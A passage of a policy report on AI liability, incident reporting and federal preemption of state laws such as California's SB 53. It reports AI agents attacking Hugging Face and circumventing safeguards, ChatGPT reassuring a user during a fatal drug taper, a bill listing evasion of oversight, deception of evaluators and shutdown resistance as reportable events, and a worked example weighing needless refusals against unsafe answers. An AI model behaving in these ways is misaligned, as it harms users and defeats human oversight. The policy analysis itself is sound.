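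The effect of lawsuits on conduct has been studied most in medicine. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) examines the care of American military patients. Active-duty personnel could not sue over careless treatment at a military hospital, but their relatives could, and so could anyone treated at a civilian hospital. When some base hospitals closed, patients moved to civilian ones for reasons unrelated to their health. The study found that inpatient spending was about 5% lower where patients could not sue, with no measurable harm to them. This suggests that the threat of lawsuits led to extra care that did little good.

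*The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable complications in hospitals became more common in states that capped malpractice damages in the early 2000s, compared with states without new caps. However, Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies of malpractice liability and the quality of care, and most of those studies found no link, which is a reason not to expect a large effect from liability.

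Doctors, like AI developers, give advice that can kill. But malpractice insurance usually pays the damages, and its price often depends little on a doctor's own record, which weakens any incentive lawsuits give doctors to be more careful. A developer that pays its own damages should respond more strongly to lawsuits. By changing one model, it can also improve or worsen the advice it gives millions of people at once.

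Small aircraft show how liability can affect users as well as manufacturers. In 1994 Congress barred most suits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, compared planes on either side of that age limit before and after the law. Ending manufacturers' liability was associated with a 13.6% fall in the probability of an accident. For example, owners flew less at night and filed more flight plans.

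The manufacturers had finished designing the planes in the study decades earlier, so the study is weak evidence of how liability affects new designs, and it doesn't show that chatbots would become safer if nobody could sue. Its lesson about users may apply to an adult who can check medical advice with a doctor, but it doesn't apply to a 14-year-old who believes that a chatbot loves him, or to Hugging Face.

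Vaccines are the usual example of liability driving out useful products. In 1984, amid a wave of lawsuits, two of the three American companies that sold the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough stopped distributing it. Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation fund and limits on lawsuits. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) found that three policies favourable to vaccine makers, including the 1986 law, were associated with 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines for the diseases concerned. The other two policies increased demand for vaccines, so liability protection alone cannot explain the increase in trials. The nearest parallel in AI is Character.AI's exit from open-ended chat with minors, but a role-play chatbot does not prevent disease as a vaccine does.

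Studies of reporting duties give somewhat more encouraging results. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used the fact that states adopted data-breach notification laws in different years to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1%. Wei and Heim cite a larger fall of 10.1% in complaints, though the two figures measure different things.

Mining provides a closer test of the effect of publicity. From 2010, mining companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission had to include safety violations in their financial reports, although the government already published the same records elsewhere. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared these companies' mines with those of companies outside the rule and found that safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, while productivity fell by about 0.9%.

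These results don't transfer easily to SB 53. Breach laws require companies to tell customers when their data has been stolen, so that the customers can protect themselves, and the mining rule required companies to disclose safety records to investors. Under SB 53, incident reports go to a California office that keeps them confidential. The safety frameworks that developers publish are more like the mining disclosures, but they describe a company's plans rather than an inspector's findings.

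### Unwanted responses

ChatGPT was too cautious for some users while OpenAI was facing its first wave of lawsuits. When it withdrew GPT-4o, the company said that it was still working on "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses". But it did not attribute this caution to the lawsuits, and it was trying to reduce refusals and build a less restricted version for adults. Those efforts run counter to the most common prediction, which is that fear of lawsuits will make developers refuse to give useful advice.

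Bowen Wan's parents sued OpenAI after she died while reducing her epilepsy drug. The New York Times reviewed her chat history and found that she expressed concern at least 158 times about reducing the drug, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. The complaint and press accounts say that ChatGPT sometimes reassured her when it should have urged her to get medical help. OpenAI says newer models are better at recognising such situations.

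A fair test would have to count both unsafe answers and needless refusals. Suppose researchers put 1,000 harmless medical questions and 100 dangerous ones to an old model and a new one. The old model refuses 20 of the harmless questions and gives unsafe answers to 30 of the dangerous ones. The new model refuses 150 and gives 5 unsafe answers. That is 25 fewer unsafe answers but 130 more needless refusals, and whether the change is worthwhile depends on how serious each error is. Even then, the test would not show whether lawyers were the reason for the change.

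Restrictions can also push users elsewhere. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Axios that teenagers without a safe option would go to a less safe one. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing Character.AI, welcomed the company's ban but worried about how suddenly losing its characters would affect young users who had come to depend on them. Both concerns are plausible, but neither comes with figures on what the teenagers did next.

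There is no good evidence that lawsuits or reporting duties have led developers to broaden their disclaimers. After Wan's parents sued, OpenAI stressed to reporters that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care, but that is not a new warning in the product. The claim that developers now write down less about risks is also conjecture. OpenAI has published more since the suits began, including test results in August 2026 on how its models handle sensitive conversations with under-18s. But a cautious lawyer would cut back on internal memos first, and outsiders can't see those. The San Francisco cases could eventually reveal whether engineers stopped recording their concerns.

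Settling lawsuits confidentially is the only unwanted response by developers for which there is firm evidence. Character.AI and Google reached confidential settlements less than two months after Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats took effect, so any internal documents that explain the ban may never become public.

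## How does the federal approach differ from the states', and could it override them?

As of early December 2026, no federal law requires AI developers in general to report incidents, and none overrides the state laws that do. Congress could change both. One pending bill would add a federal reporting requirement to the state ones, and another would replace them. President Trump has tried to curb state AI laws without Congress, which is much harder than doing it through legislation.

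### What federal agencies can compel now

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order a company to answer questions and hand over documents. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive conduct, much as a state attorney general can. But it generally can't collect a civil penalty for a first deception unless the company has also broken an FTC rule or an earlier order. California can seek a civil penalty for the first violation.

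The Securities and Exchange Commission requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The rule concerns a company's own systems and data, so a developer whose agent breaks into another company's servers may not have to disclose the break-in. The rule doesn't cover privately held developers.

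The Commerce Department can stop a company from sending controlled technology abroad without a licence. The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models was an export-control order. Export controls can limit who gets access to a model, but they don't create a general duty to report accidents to the government.

Other federal measures depend on companies' agreement. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) lists a June executive order that directs officials to develop a voluntary framework with frontier developers. On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. No court can enforce it, but a company that advertised its compliance and then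 ignored the accord might face a deception claim.

The federal government once required reports from frontier developers. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about their training plans and safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The same computing threshold now appears in the state laws, which a president can't revoke.

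National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that Democratic leaders of House committees have also asked five frontier companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies can decline the request, but Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas when they take over the committees in January 2027.

### Moran's bill: report within seven days

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the most direct federal reporting bill in June. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Commerce Secretary would have 180 days to decide which models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Developers of those models would then have to report certain events within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that they had happened. Reportable events would include:

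- a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive evaluators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems;
- theft of model weights, or an attempted theft with a credible chance of success;
- capabilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction;
- evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious security implications;
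- near misses that only luck or an outsider's action prevented from becoming serious.

None of these categories requires anyone to be hurt. The exclusion for safety tests is also narrower than California's. It covers misbehaviour that a test was designed to elicit, but only if the model isn't in production use and the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do in production.

The bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack if Commerce had designated OpenAI's models. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were responsible, so a report on the attack would have been due by 27 July. If the outage on 4 July had given the company reason to believe its agents were circumventing safeguards, a report would have been due by 11 July, while the attack was still under way.

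Commerce would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report about an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. It could issue subpoenas, inspect records, order corrections and impose penalties of up to $2 million per day of violation.

In return, developers would get considerable protection. Plaintiffs couldn't obtain the report or use it in court against the developer, although they could prove the same facts with independent evidence. Federal and state officials could use the submitted information to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting duty, but not to regulate the developer or bring any other enforcement action. The bill doesn't require anyone to notify victims.

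Moran's bill has no clause overriding state reporting laws, so a developer might have to report the same event to the Commerce Department, California and, from January 2027, New York and Illinois. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) listed Moran as the only sponsor in July, when the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. There appears to have been no vote on it since.

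### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, began with a much larger proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which they released as a discussion draft on 4 June. Its frontier provisions would have required incident reports within 15 days. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft would also have protected whistleblowers and given a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI systems.

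The draft would also have suspended state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. DLA Piper concluded that this could cover the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the suspension was still narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025.

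State legislators from both parties asked Congress to remove the suspension. They included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They predicted in their letter that companies would "weaponize such a provision in court", Broadband Breakfast reported. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its effect on state law made it harmful on balance.

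Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-safety part as a separate bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three groups:

- **Frontier developers**, which train models above the 10^26 threshold, must report critical safety incidents and publish information about each new model.
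- **Large frontier developers** must also register, publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. They have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.
- **Very large frontier developers**, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years, must also retain a federally licensed verification organisation. It would assess their safety measures at least every six months.

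The spending test covers companies that spend a lot before they have many customers, but a developer with almost no revenue would still be exempt from the heavier duties.

The FRONTIER Act borrows the states' four categories of critical safety incident but removes the requirement of death or injury from two of them. The theft of a frontier model's weights and the loss of control of a model would both be reportable even if nobody was hurt. The bill doesn't define "loss of control" either, but OpenAI would have struggled to deny that it had lost control of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

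A developer would have to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, and each further day counts as a separate violation, so a report ten days late could cost $10 million. Unlike the penalties in California and Illinois, this one would apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

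The bill would take away states' power to write their own reporting rules, but state attorneys general could ask to receive the reports and could sue for the federal penalties. If the US Attorney General later sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait.

Unlike Moran's bill, this one gives Commerce no general power to subpoena a developer's records after an incident. It also lacks the draft's protection for whistleblowers.

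#### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if a company uses the model only internally. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could bring up to ten years in prison. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model for this reason in any other way.

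The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* objects to giving wide discretion over models to officials, who could use it to punish companies whose output they dislike. It calls for a clear threshold and a hearing before a judge. The bill partly meets this objection by requiring a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But estimating a risk of that size leaves plenty of room for judgement. A developer could ask Commerce for a hearing on a provisional order, but courts could consider only constitutional claims against it until Commerce issued a final order.

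The FRONTIER Act remains in committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to Energy and Commerce the day it was introduced. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### Federal bills on liability

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for defective design or missing warnings. State attorneys general and the US Attorney General could also sue. For claims under the act, the classification would settle whether a chatbot is a product, an issue the San Francisco families otherwise have to win under state law.

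The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could give people stronger protection. A family could therefore gain a federal claim without losing its state claims. The Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill.

According to National Law Review, Trahan's CLAIM Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable if an AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it, and it would not displace state law. This suits a case like Hugging Face's well, because hacking is unlawful when a person does it and the victim would not have to prove that an agent is a defective product. Crowell & Moring also lists the AI Agent Accountability Act, a Senate bill by Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy that would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents.

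Bills that the current Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce them, but committees will have to start over.

### Three ways federal law can displace state law

Congress can displace state law expressly, by writing a clause that says so. The main dispute is then usually over what the clause covers.

Field preemption occurs when federal regulation is so thorough that courts infer that Congress left no room for the states. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that the federal government occupied the field of nuclear safety. A year later, it ruled that federal law didn't preempt a jury's award of punitive damages against a nuclear company whose worker, Karen Silkwood, had been contaminated with plutonium. So federal control over safety rules doesn't necessarily end lawsuits under state tort law, even in nuclear power, which is far more heavily regulated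 than AI.

Under conflict preemption, federal law overrides a state law when a company can't obey both, or when the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose. Different deadlines usually don't create a conflict. If federal law required a report within 72 hours and California allowed 15 days, a developer could satisfy both by reporting to each government within 72 hours. A conflict would arise if a federal order prohibited the developer from revealing a security flaw that a state required it to describe.

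Obstruction is harder to predict, and it can defeat a tort claim even when Congress has tried to protect such claims. In the 1980s a federal safety standard deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. An injured driver later sued Honda because her car had no airbag. The governing statute preserved liability under common law, the rules developed by judges, but in 2000 the Supreme Court rejected her claim because it would have obstructed the government's policy of allowing a choice.

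An AI developer could argue that federal law overrides a state lawsuit if the Commerce Department had deliberately allowed several ways to contain agents and a jury held the developer liable for using one of them. Its case would be weaker if the federal rule only set a minimum. In 2009, for example, the Supreme Court let a patient sue a drugmaker over an inadequate warning even though federal regulators had approved the label.

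### How one clause can end reporting duties or lawsuits

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would prohibit states from adopting or enforcing any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement that imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning incident reporting, outside audits or transparency about catastrophic risk.

SB 53's reporting duty clearly falls within the third area. The clause covers enforcing a law as well as adopting one, so it reaches existing laws despite the word "new". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the clause as matching the functions that the federal act would take over, and the sponsors expected it to displace all three state frontier laws.

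The same section would still allow a family's negligence suit, because it preserves generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers. It also preserves state laws that protect minors from harmful AI, so the companion chatbot rules in California's SB 243 would probably survive where they concern children. California's consumer-protection claims over OpenAI's past statements should survive too. An order requiring OpenAI to send the attorney general regular incident reports would be less secure, because incident reporting is one of the three areas.

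But the section doesn't mention tort law. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for certain medical devices also barred tort claims, since a damages award effectively requires a manufacturer to behave differently. A developer could therefore argue that a claim for failing to warn of a catastrophic risk imposes a disclosure requirement. The exception for general laws is a good answer to that argument, but Congress could avoid the dispute by explicitly exempting tort claims. Section 121 of the Great American AI Act exempted common-law remedies, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

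Small changes of wording can have large effects. The clauses in this table are invented.

| Federal clause | SB 53's reporting duty | A family's negligence suit |
|---|---|---|
| **"No state may require an AI developer to report safety incidents to a government."** | Ends | Continues |
| **"No state may impose any requirement concerning the safety of an AI model."** | Ends | In doubt, because courts may count tort duties as requirements |
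| **The second clause, plus "This does not affect common-law remedies."** | Ends | Probably continues, unless it conflicts with a federal rule |
| **The second clause, plus "Requirements include duties under common law."** | Ends | Ends, if it concerns the model's safety |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verification organisation, which audits AI models, would be "immune from suit and liability under Federal and State law" for losses from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed. The only exception is for deliberate misconduct that kills or seriously injures someone, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If Congress applied the same clause to frontier developers, it would abolish most claims over an AI catastrophe.

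#### A gap between state and federal rules

The preemption section has no delayed start date, but Commerce would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, California could lose the power to enforce its reporting duty that day, while the federal system might not exist until 28 August. Developers could volunteer information in the meantime. Large developers wouldn't have to publish a federal safety framework until March 2028.

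The bill also doesn't make preemption depend on the federal duties staying in force. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules on free speech grounds, for example, the bar on state transparency rules might remain. Two short amendments could fix both problems. One would keep each state duty in force until the corresponding federal duty takes effect, and the other would restore the state duty if a court strikes down the federal one.

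### Why an executive order can't repeal SB 53

Under the Constitution, federal statutes, treaties and the Constitution itself take priority over state law. An executive order, which isn't on that list, tells federal officials how to use powers they already have, so it can displace a state law only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power. A federal agency can sometimes override state law with a regulation, but only if Congress has given it the authority to do so.

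Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025, therefore works against state AI laws indirectly. Besides setting up the Justice Department's litigation task force, it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It also led the FTC to propose a policy statement. On 1 July 2026 the agency sought comments on its view that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" as far as it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The group is right that a policy statement can't do so by itself, because a court would have to agree that an existing federal statute conflicts with the state law.

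The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) announced the task force to staff on 9 January. Blocking a state law through the task force is a slow process. According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department must first identify the law and refer it, the Justice Department must sue, and a court must then block the law. IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* quotes a critic of the draft order who found it odd to argue that state laws were preempted when Congress hadn't acted.

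#### The Colorado case

When the Justice Department did go to court, it relied on the Constitution instead. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over a 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems, and the department joined the case about two weeks later. The department alleged that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause by compelling discrimination based on race, sex and other characteristics, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* notes that this appeared to be the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the executive order. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that Colorado's was the only state AI law the order had singled out.

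Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request to block it. On 14 May, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that dropped many of the original safety and testing requirements. The lawsuit may have contributed to the change, but Colorado's legislators had already been trying to amend and delay the law.

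The arguments in the Colorado complaint would be of little use against SB 53, since a duty to report accidents doesn't involve race or sex. The federal government could argue that SB 53 compels companies to speak or burdens interstate commerce. The commerce argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules for pork from other states. No federal lawsuit against the California, New York or Illinois frontier laws appears to have been filed by early December 2026.

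Political pressure has worked faster than litigation. A Utah House committee approved a frontier AI bill without dissent, but the bill died after a single letter from the White House. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back next session, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

### States and the federal government compared

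| | States | Federal government |
|---|---|---|
| **Duties now** | California requires incident reports; New York and Illinois follow on 1 January 2027 | No general duty to report AI incidents |
| **Classified information** | Little routine access | Direct access through intelligence and defence agencies |
| **Expertise** | Small offices, often with other responsibilities; experienced consumer-protection lawyers | A specialist centre for testing AI, plus cybersecurity and weapons experts |
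| **Remedies** | Civil penalties, court orders and compensation through tort suits | FTC orders, export restrictions and criminal prosecution under existing law; few ways to compensate victims |
| **Speed** | Three frontier laws between September 2025 and July 2026 | Executive action can be fast but is easy to reverse; Congress has passed no frontier safety law |
| **Uniformity** | Each state can set its own rules, though the three frontier laws are similar | One rule can cover the whole country |

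The federal government's clearest advantage over the states is its access to classified information. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, federal investigators might recognise the thieves from earlier operations, while a state emergency office would probably know only what the developer told it. Federal agencies that receive California's reports don't have to share what they know in return.

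The states offer stronger remedies than the federal government. Federal officials can restrict an export or investigate a false claim, but a bereaved family usually depends on state tort law for compensation. Congress could create a federal right to sue, as the AI LEAD Act would, but if it abolished state claims without replacing them, families would have almost no way to get compensation.

### The case for one national rule

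A frontier model can harm people outside the state where it was developed. If a model trained in San Francisco helps someone attack a hospital in Ohio, the victims had no vote on California's safety rules. Other Ohioans have no vote on them either, though the rules may delay products they want to use. Congress represents people in both states, and it can pay for technical staff that no single state is likely to hire.

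Conflicting laws also cost money. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the panel on 1 December that some states require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use to do it. According to Keith, Schruers warned that small businesses would find such inconsistencies particularly expensive and might withdraw from some states.

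Schruers' group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast points out that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, which depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging the cost of reporting a frontier incident.

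That cost should be modest, because the three frontier laws are so similar that a developer can send largely the same facts to all three offices. The argument for a single rule is stronger for children's data and for audits, since each of the three states could demand its own expensive inspection of the same laboratory.

OpenAI has proposed reaching a national standard through the states, an idea it calls "reverse federalism". States would pass matching laws, and Congress could later adopt the common version. This offers companies much of the consistency they want without leaving the public unprotected while Congress debates. But states that copy the first state's law also copy its mistakes, as New York did with California's narrow rule on stolen weights.

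### The case for letting states experiment

States have produced rules that Congress can now improve. California defined a critical safety incident, New York and Illinois shortened California's reporting deadline, and the FRONTIER Act removed most of the definition's injury requirement. If the Senate had kept the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, Congress would have had less experience to draw on, and OpenAI might have faced no American frontier reporting law in July 2026.

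Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", a phrase that goes back to a 1932 Supreme Court opinion. He accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wants states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He also opposes a three-year freeze, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The Hugging Face attack supports his argument, because it took place only ten months after California enacted SB 53 and it exposed a gap that few legislators had discussed.

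The laboratory comparison has a weakness, though. A good experiment compares people who receive a treatment with people who don't, but the same few frontier developers will be subject to the California, New York and Illinois laws at once, and they will probably follow the strictest one everywhere. If break-ins become less common in 2027, nobody will be able to tell which state's law caused the decline. States can still learn which definitions produce useful reports and whether a small office can handle them.

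Having several regulators also protects against the failure of any one of them. A federal agency can lose its budget or become more lenient after an election, and if there were only a single national rule, there would then be no backup. This is a practical concern because the administration is trying to stop state laws. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reports that the White House's legislative proposal in March put it in conflict with both Republican and Democratic states.

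### After the November elections

The elections of 3 November made a broad federal override much less likely. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues, and Democratic proposals mostly treat federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will still need support from at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, enacting it would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

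Federal agencies can continue their current approach without new legislation. Jones Walker notes that the executive order, the litigation task force and the FTC's policy statements remained in place after the election. Congress can investigate these measures or pass a spending bill that restricts their funding, although Trump could veto the bill.

Several Democrats have published plans for mandatory reporting. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, wants developers to promptly report incidents, including loss of control over agents and failures of important safeguards. Moran and two Democrats now lead a House group on AI safety with more than two dozen members. The group plans to help write bills and to assess the causes of AI incidents for Congress.

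The most important change so far is Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, which would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that it would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build more capable AI with little human involvement. By late November, Trahan had released a summary but not the full text.

Her version would need a good test for deciding which law is weaker. Under the July bill's penalties, a developer that files its first late report ten days after the deadline could owe $10 million, while New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. For a second late report, filed one day after the deadline, the federal maximum is $1 million and New York's is $3 million. Each law is stricter in one case, so a court couldn't simply keep the stricter one. Congress could avoid years of litigation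 by comparing individual provisions or naming an official to decide. It could also list the state laws that survive.
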